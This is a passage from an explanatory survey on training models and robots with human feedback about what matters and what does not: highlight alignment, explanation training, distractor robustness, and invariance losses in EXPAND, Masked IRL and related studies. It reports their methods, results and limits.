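All of these models are small by current standards, and some recent work with marked words still uses BERT. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) aligned one attention head with the words that annotators had marked in offensive and hateful posts. The overlap between attention and the marks rose from 0.130 to 0.539, but accuracy rose only from 69.0% to 69.6%. Removing the words with the most attention affected performance about as much as it did in plain BERT (0.417 against 0.447), so there is little sign that the model relied on those words more than plain BERT did.

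The effect on bias was mixed. The model became better at telling toxic posts about identity groups from harmless posts that mention no group. It became worse at telling toxic from harmless posts when both mention a group, and its score fell from 0.762 to 0.714. One possible reason is that annotators often mark a group's name as part of a hateful phrase, while the attention loss does not apply to harmless posts that use the same name. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) re-implements this method to compare all-or-nothing marks with graded ones.

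Developers can train large language models on marked passages of the models' own answers, but the models more often learn from written explanations, frequently produced by another model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without explanations written by GPT-3.5. When trained with explanations, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning could also help at test time. Explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks overall. They helped most on hard tasks.

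Explanations from people have also given mixed results. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) trained models to match people's decisions about when to depart from a rule, such as a spending limit. GPT-4o's refusal rate differed from people's by an average of 29.3 percentage points after training on their yes-or-no decisions, and by 15.9 points after training on their full explanations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on the yes-or-no decisions worked slightly better.

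Zhu and colleagues kept only explanations that led to the right answer, which does not ensure the reasoning was sound. *R-Align* (2026) documents the same problem in reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. Such a model can choose the right answer for a bad reason, so *R-Align* also checks the reasoning against a reference judgement.

Misleading text still causes errors in larger models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to 11 benchmarks and tested seven models, mostly from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the question. Text of the second kind lowered the average score most for all seven models, as it had in Chen's experiments. Newer models may resist it better.

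They then trained Qwen3-4B on problems with added distractors and, in some cases, a helpful hint written by a language model. Its average score on the benchmarks with look-alike text was 24.6 before training. Imitating worked solutions lowered the score to 16.7, while reinforcement learning with a reward for the right answer raised it to 31.5. Adding a reward for identifying the helpful information in the reasoning raised it further to 33.4, so most of the improvement came from practising on problems with distractors using the answer reward alone.

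## Feedback that also says what does not matter

Training on passages with added distractors changes part of the input while keeping the right answer the same. Human highlights can be used to choose which part to change. The person marks what matters, the training method alters everything else, and the learner has to give the same output as before.

Let $h$ again be 1 at marked positions and 0 elsewhere, and let $\tilde x$ be an altered version of the input $x$, for example a blurred one. An invariance loss penalizes the difference between the two outputs:

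$$L_{\text{inv}}=\big|f(x)-f\big(h\odot x+(1-h)\odot\tilde x\big)\big|$$

The invariance loss compares the network's outputs directly, so it penalizes any dependence on the unmarked part that the alteration reveals. A matching loss works on a map of importance, which can miss what the network relies on. The invariance loss also limits how the network uses the unmarked part of complete inputs, which masked training does not do.

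In the example of the cup, the gripper and the lamp, marking the release step lets the learner switch the lamp on and off. The loss then removes the lamp's weight, but the cup and the gripper still share the reward. Suppose the person can exclude a sensor reading instead of a time step, and says that the gripper's position does not matter. The learner can then change the gripper reading while the cup stays on the coaster. This changes the reward by $|w_B|$, and removing that dependence too leaves the whole reward on the cup. The clip of the empty gripper had the same effect, but someone had to record it. Excluding a reading works only because the cup and the gripper have separate readings, which the pixels inside a marked box usually do not provide.

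### Blurring what the person left unmarked

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, applied the principle to agents that learn a game by playing it. In their method, EXPAND, a person watches a replay every few episodes, judges actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that mattered. The agent estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the future reward it expects from action $a$ in state $s$. One loss pushes the value of a good action up to the highest in that state and the value of a bad action below the next best. The method then makes $g=5$ copies of the state, $f_1(s)$ to $f_5(s)$, each blurred to a different degree outside the boxes, and requires the values of all the actions in the set $\mathcal A$ to stay the same:

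$$L_I=\frac1g\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\big|Q(s,a)-Q(f_i(s),a)\big|$$

The person's judgement of the action also applies to each blurred copy. Using the copies for only one of these two purposes helped, and using them for both worked best.

The tasks were Pixel-Taxi, in which a taxi on a small grid has to fetch the right passenger, and the Atari games Pong, Asterix, Enduro (cut to 1,000 steps) and Montezuma's Revenge (first room only). In the main experiments, trained agents supplied the judgements and hand-written rules placed the boxes. EXPAND learned a near-optimal policy in Pixel-Taxi and Pong with 35% fewer samples than methods that used the judgements alone. In Enduro, it needed 80,000 samples to score consistently above 60, while DQN-TAMER, an existing method without boxes, needed 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same agent without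 boxes.

Guan and colleagues also trained an agent to match its internal attention map to the boxes. This agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks, perhaps because the matching loss conflicted with pursuing reward. The researchers tried only one design for the map, and matching has helped in other settings, so the result does not rule it out for reinforcement learning. Another agent learned to predict the boxes and used its predictions to filter the image, which helped only in Pong.

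Two controls did not use the boxes. One blurred the whole image, and the other cropped it at random. Neither helped, and both made some tasks harder, so the benefit did not come from altering the images alone. However, blurring the whole image also degrades the objects that matter, so boxes in random places would have been a stricter control. The results show faster learning from the same feedback, but they do not test whether the method prevents causal confusion, because none of the tasks contained a deliberately added spurious correlate.

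### Why small changes are not enough

The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues also makes a network insensitive to changes in the unmarked part, but only to very small ones around each training example. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane and penalized its gradient along the vertical axis, which was irrelevant. The penalty made the boundary between the classes vertical at every training point, but the boundary curved in the gaps between points. Only a strong additional penalty on the size of the network's parameters straightened it.

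They support this with a theorem about Gaussian process regression, a method that fits smooth functions to data. Even if the gradient along the irrelevant feature is exactly zero at every training point, changing that feature can still shift the output by an amount that grows with the size of the change. Keeping this shift small requires a very smooth function. In practice, developers can only smooth a network as a whole, which also makes it less sensitive to the features that matter.

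Heo and colleagues therefore train on larger changes. Their loss asks for the right label $y$ even after the most damaging change to the unmarked part:

$$L=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot(1-h)),y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on a label, $\kappa$ limits how far each unmarked feature may move, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. One version searches for the worst change by following the gradient, but may not find it. Another calculates an upper limit on the harm any allowed change could do, but works well only for small networks. A simpler version averages over random changes.

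Random changes work poorly when many irrelevant features carry the same information. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features each equal the label in training, while the relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. If a linear model trains with independent noise of variance 1 added to each irrelevant feature, the relevant feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. For $K=10$, that weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but 0.10 with 90, because independent noise averages out over many copies. Replacing the whole unmarked region with the same region from another image would avoid this, because the copies would all change together.

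The table gives accuracy on the group of images where each method did worst, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Digits beside a decoy | Diseased leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst change, found by search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst change, by upper limit | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
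| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Upper limit and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The digit task is a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half the image, so hundreds of pixels reveal the label. Combining the gradient penalty with the upper-limit method helped a lot on this task. Used alone, the gradient penalty weakened the response to the digit as well as the decoy, while the upper-limit method left some response to the decoy.

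In the skin images, about half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, so a network could use a missing patch as a sign of cancer. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. Adding a search for the worst change to the penalty gave a better balance, with 69.6% on harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers. The leaf results are weaker evidence, because the test replaced the background with a constant colour, which is close to the kind of change the methods train for.

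### From an instruction to a mask

Robots often receive their state as a list of separate readings, so a person can exclude one reading and keep another from the same moment. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) let people do this in ordinary language. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Their robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and its state is a list of 19 numbers that give positions and orientations.

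The person demonstrates a path and adds an instruction $\ell$, such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, then returns a mask $m$ with a 1 for each number that matters. In this case, those are the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training adds random noise to one excluded number at a time and penalizes any change in the reward $r$:

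$$L_{\text{mask}}=\sum_s\sum_j(1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\big|$$

The state $s^{(j)}$ is $s$ with noise added to number $j$. Training keeps the ordinary loss on the demonstrations, because the mask shows that the laptop's position matters but not whether to approach or avoid the laptop. Changing the numbers one at a time also avoids the averaging problem. If a linear reward spreads a total weight of 0.9 over 90 excluded numbers, the loss adds up the 90 small changes, and the penalty is as large as if one number had all the weight.

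Hwang and colleagues simulated people with preferences sampled from a set of 242, using 40 for training and 30 for testing. They measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two unseen paths higher. A model that received the same instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as the model with masks.

They also tested the simpler method of setting every excluded number to zero. With perfect masks this worked nearly as well, but needed up to a third more demonstrations. With the language model's masks it did poorly, and the gap widened as demonstrations were added. Demonstrations can outweigh a mistaken penalty, but they can't restore a number that has been set to zero. Even with the penalty, errors in the masks removed about a quarter of the improvement on a real robot. The paths chosen by the learned reward lost 59.4% less true reward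 with perfect masks than without masks, and 44.8% less with the language model's masks.

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away". When they do, a second language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, the model completes the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". Its completions were correct 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how well the masks fitted six simple preferences. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that were marked.

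| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Incomplete | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Completed by the language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Completing the instruction removed many irrelevant numbers from the mask, but the mask also missed slightly more of the relevant ones. Missing a relevant number is the worse mistake because the loss then trains the reward to ignore that number. Even so, masks from completed instructions gave the best results on new preferences, with a success rate 21.4% above that of the unmasked model with incomplete instructions.

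*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar comparison. A language model contrasts a person's demonstration with the robot's own best attempt and names one feature that explains the difference. In a task where the robot had to avoid a laptop on the way to new destinations, paths based on the resulting reward scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 for a reward learned from the full state and 0.37 for random paths. Peng and colleagues note that the method works only when the language model's assumptions agree with what the person wants.

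### Features that matter only sometimes

A car slowing down in the next lane may be about to turn, and a self-driving car that also slows down could cause a collision behind it. At a pedestrian crossing, the same car may be braking for someone the self-driving car cannot see. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that a fixed mask is dangerous at the crossing if it excludes the neighbouring car's speed, and dangerous elsewhere if it includes it.

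Their method has two stages. In the first, people mark which features a good decision should use in each of a small share of the training examples, and a model learns to predict these marks for the rest. In the second, another model learns the task itself, while training alters or deletes the features that the first model predicts are irrelevant.

De Haan and colleagues had shown with the confounded Atari games that a policy plays worse when it is given its previous action. Ghosal and colleagues tested a case where the previous action is useful. They used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and added noise to the car's measured speed in some places. In those places, the previous action is the best clue to which way the car is moving. The lowest possible score is −200, for never reaching the top.

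| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always has the previous action | −194.0 |
| Never has the previous action | −170.4 |
| De Haan and colleagues' intervention method | −188.3 |
| Two-stage method | −139.5 |

The intervention method looks for one set of causes that holds everywhere, and often left out the previous action.

Another test used pictures of birds in which the background usually matches the species. The researchers blurred and cropped 5% of the birds so heavily that the background became useful evidence. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 67% with plain training to 72.8%. A method that was designed to protect small groups but had no information about which pictures were damaged scored 60%.

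The last test was to predict the path of a self-driving car from real traffic recordings in which people had marked the road users that affected its driving. The average error was 0.817 with plain training and 0.774 with the two-stage method. Deleting road users at random during training, a useful random-highlight control, gave 0.815, which shows that the choice of what to delete mattered. But every road user that people considered irrelevant had also been removed from the test scenes, so the scenes suited a method that trains on such scenes.

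Splitting the work into two stages adds a new way to fail. If the first model wrongly marks a braking car at a crossing as irrelevant, the second model learns to drive without taking that car into account.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

Demonstrations contain an implicit claim about what does not matter. If someone carries a mug past a laptop ten times at ten different distances, a robot will conclude that the distance is unimportant. The person may instead have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the ambiguity in a model of how likely a person is to demonstrate a path $\tau$:

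$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

The feature $\phi_i$ might be the distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully the demonstrations reflect it. The demonstrations depend only on the product $\theta_i\beta_i$, so a person who doesn't care ($\theta_i=0$, $\beta_i=1$) and one who cares but was not paying attention ($\theta_i=1$, $\beta_i=0$) produce the same data.

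Their robot uses simulated demonstrations to estimate how much each feature would vary if someone were controlling it, and looks for features that vary more than that. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on that distance. It learns from both sets of demonstrations, assigning a high $\beta_i$ to each feature only in the set where the person was probably attending to it. In simulation, the robot recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations when it made these requests than when it asked about randomly chosen features.

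Twelve people then taught a real robot under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations with no guidance, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its behaviour.

The improvement depended on the weighting. When Merker and colleagues gave every demonstration equal weight, naming the feature led to a fall of 0.017. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. Asking therefore seems to help mainly by giving the robot information about what the person was attending to, and it is less clear that the demonstrations themselves improved. The researchers also supplied the correct feature each time, so the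 study did not test whether the robot could detect a real person's oversight.

Some participants misunderstood the request. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some showed it how close it could safely go, while others kept as far away as possible. Naming a feature does not specify what the learner should do with it, and neither does highlighting a region.

### Limits of ruling things out

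EXPAND keeps everything inside the boxes sharp, so a spurious correlate inside a box appears in every altered copy, and the loss cannot discourage the model from using it. Separating the correlate from the true cause requires changing something inside the marked part, such as by excluding a single reading or rewriting a disliked passage while keeping its topic.

A loss can also remove only the dependence that its alterations reveal. Guan and colleagues chose blurring because it adds nothing new to the image, whereas a black rectangle might look like an object in some games. But a blurred lamp is still a bright patch that a network could keep responding to. In *Masked IRL*, by contrast, nine of the 19 numbers form a rotation matrix, and adding noise to one of them usually produces an impossible orientation. A reward that ignores such changes may still respond to a real rotation, which changes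 several of the numbers together. A network might also learn to recognize altered inputs and treat them differently, as may have happened with the random sentences inserted into reading passages.

The most serious mistake is to rule out something that matters. Suppose the right answer is $x_1+x_2$, where both features vary independently with variance 1, and someone declares $x_2$ irrelevant. A linear model with weight $w$ on $x_2$ has an average squared error of $(1-w)^2$. If we add a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ for using $x_2$, the total is smallest at $w=1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, the model uses only half of $x_2$'s true effect, and with $\lambda=9$ only a tenth. More data does not help, because both terms are averages over the data. People can easily make this mistake when they draw boxes around what matters, since anything they overlook counts as irrelevant.

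In VisFIS, the invariance term worked just as well with random highlights as with human ones, so an improvement from an invariance loss does not prove that the person ruled out the right things.

### The cost in human effort

The studies measured human effort in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable. In EXPAND's only experiment with people, three graduate students trained agents on Enduro for up to 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes and 2,405 without, but the agents trained with boxes still did better. The boxes took little effort because software detected and tracked the cars and lanes, so people mainly had to deselect the irrelevant ones. EXPAND also applied each judgement and its boxes to the frames from 2 to 0.2 seconds earlier, on the assumption that the same objects had mattered throughout.

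Heo and colleagues had a mask for each training image. They call making such masks by hand laborious but did not measure how long it takes. Ghosal and colleagues reduced the work by predicting most of the marks. In the bird pictures, marking 0.5% of the training examples was enough to predict the rest with 90% accuracy, and marking 10% gave 99.9%. Predictions were less accurate for traffic scenes, reaching 77% with 1% of the annotated scenes marked, 83% with 5%, and only 85% with half.

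*Masked IRL* needs only a sentence with each demonstration, and it reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Neither that study nor the simulations in *Robots That Know What to Ask* measured how long people took. In the second paper's user study, demonstrations took about as long when the robot named a feature (16.6 seconds) as when it gave no guidance (17.3 seconds). Participants reported similar workloads in these two conditions and in a third, where the robot showed its current behaviour. Five preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred to see its current behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. One of those two said that knowing exactly what confused the robot made them think harder about how to correct it.
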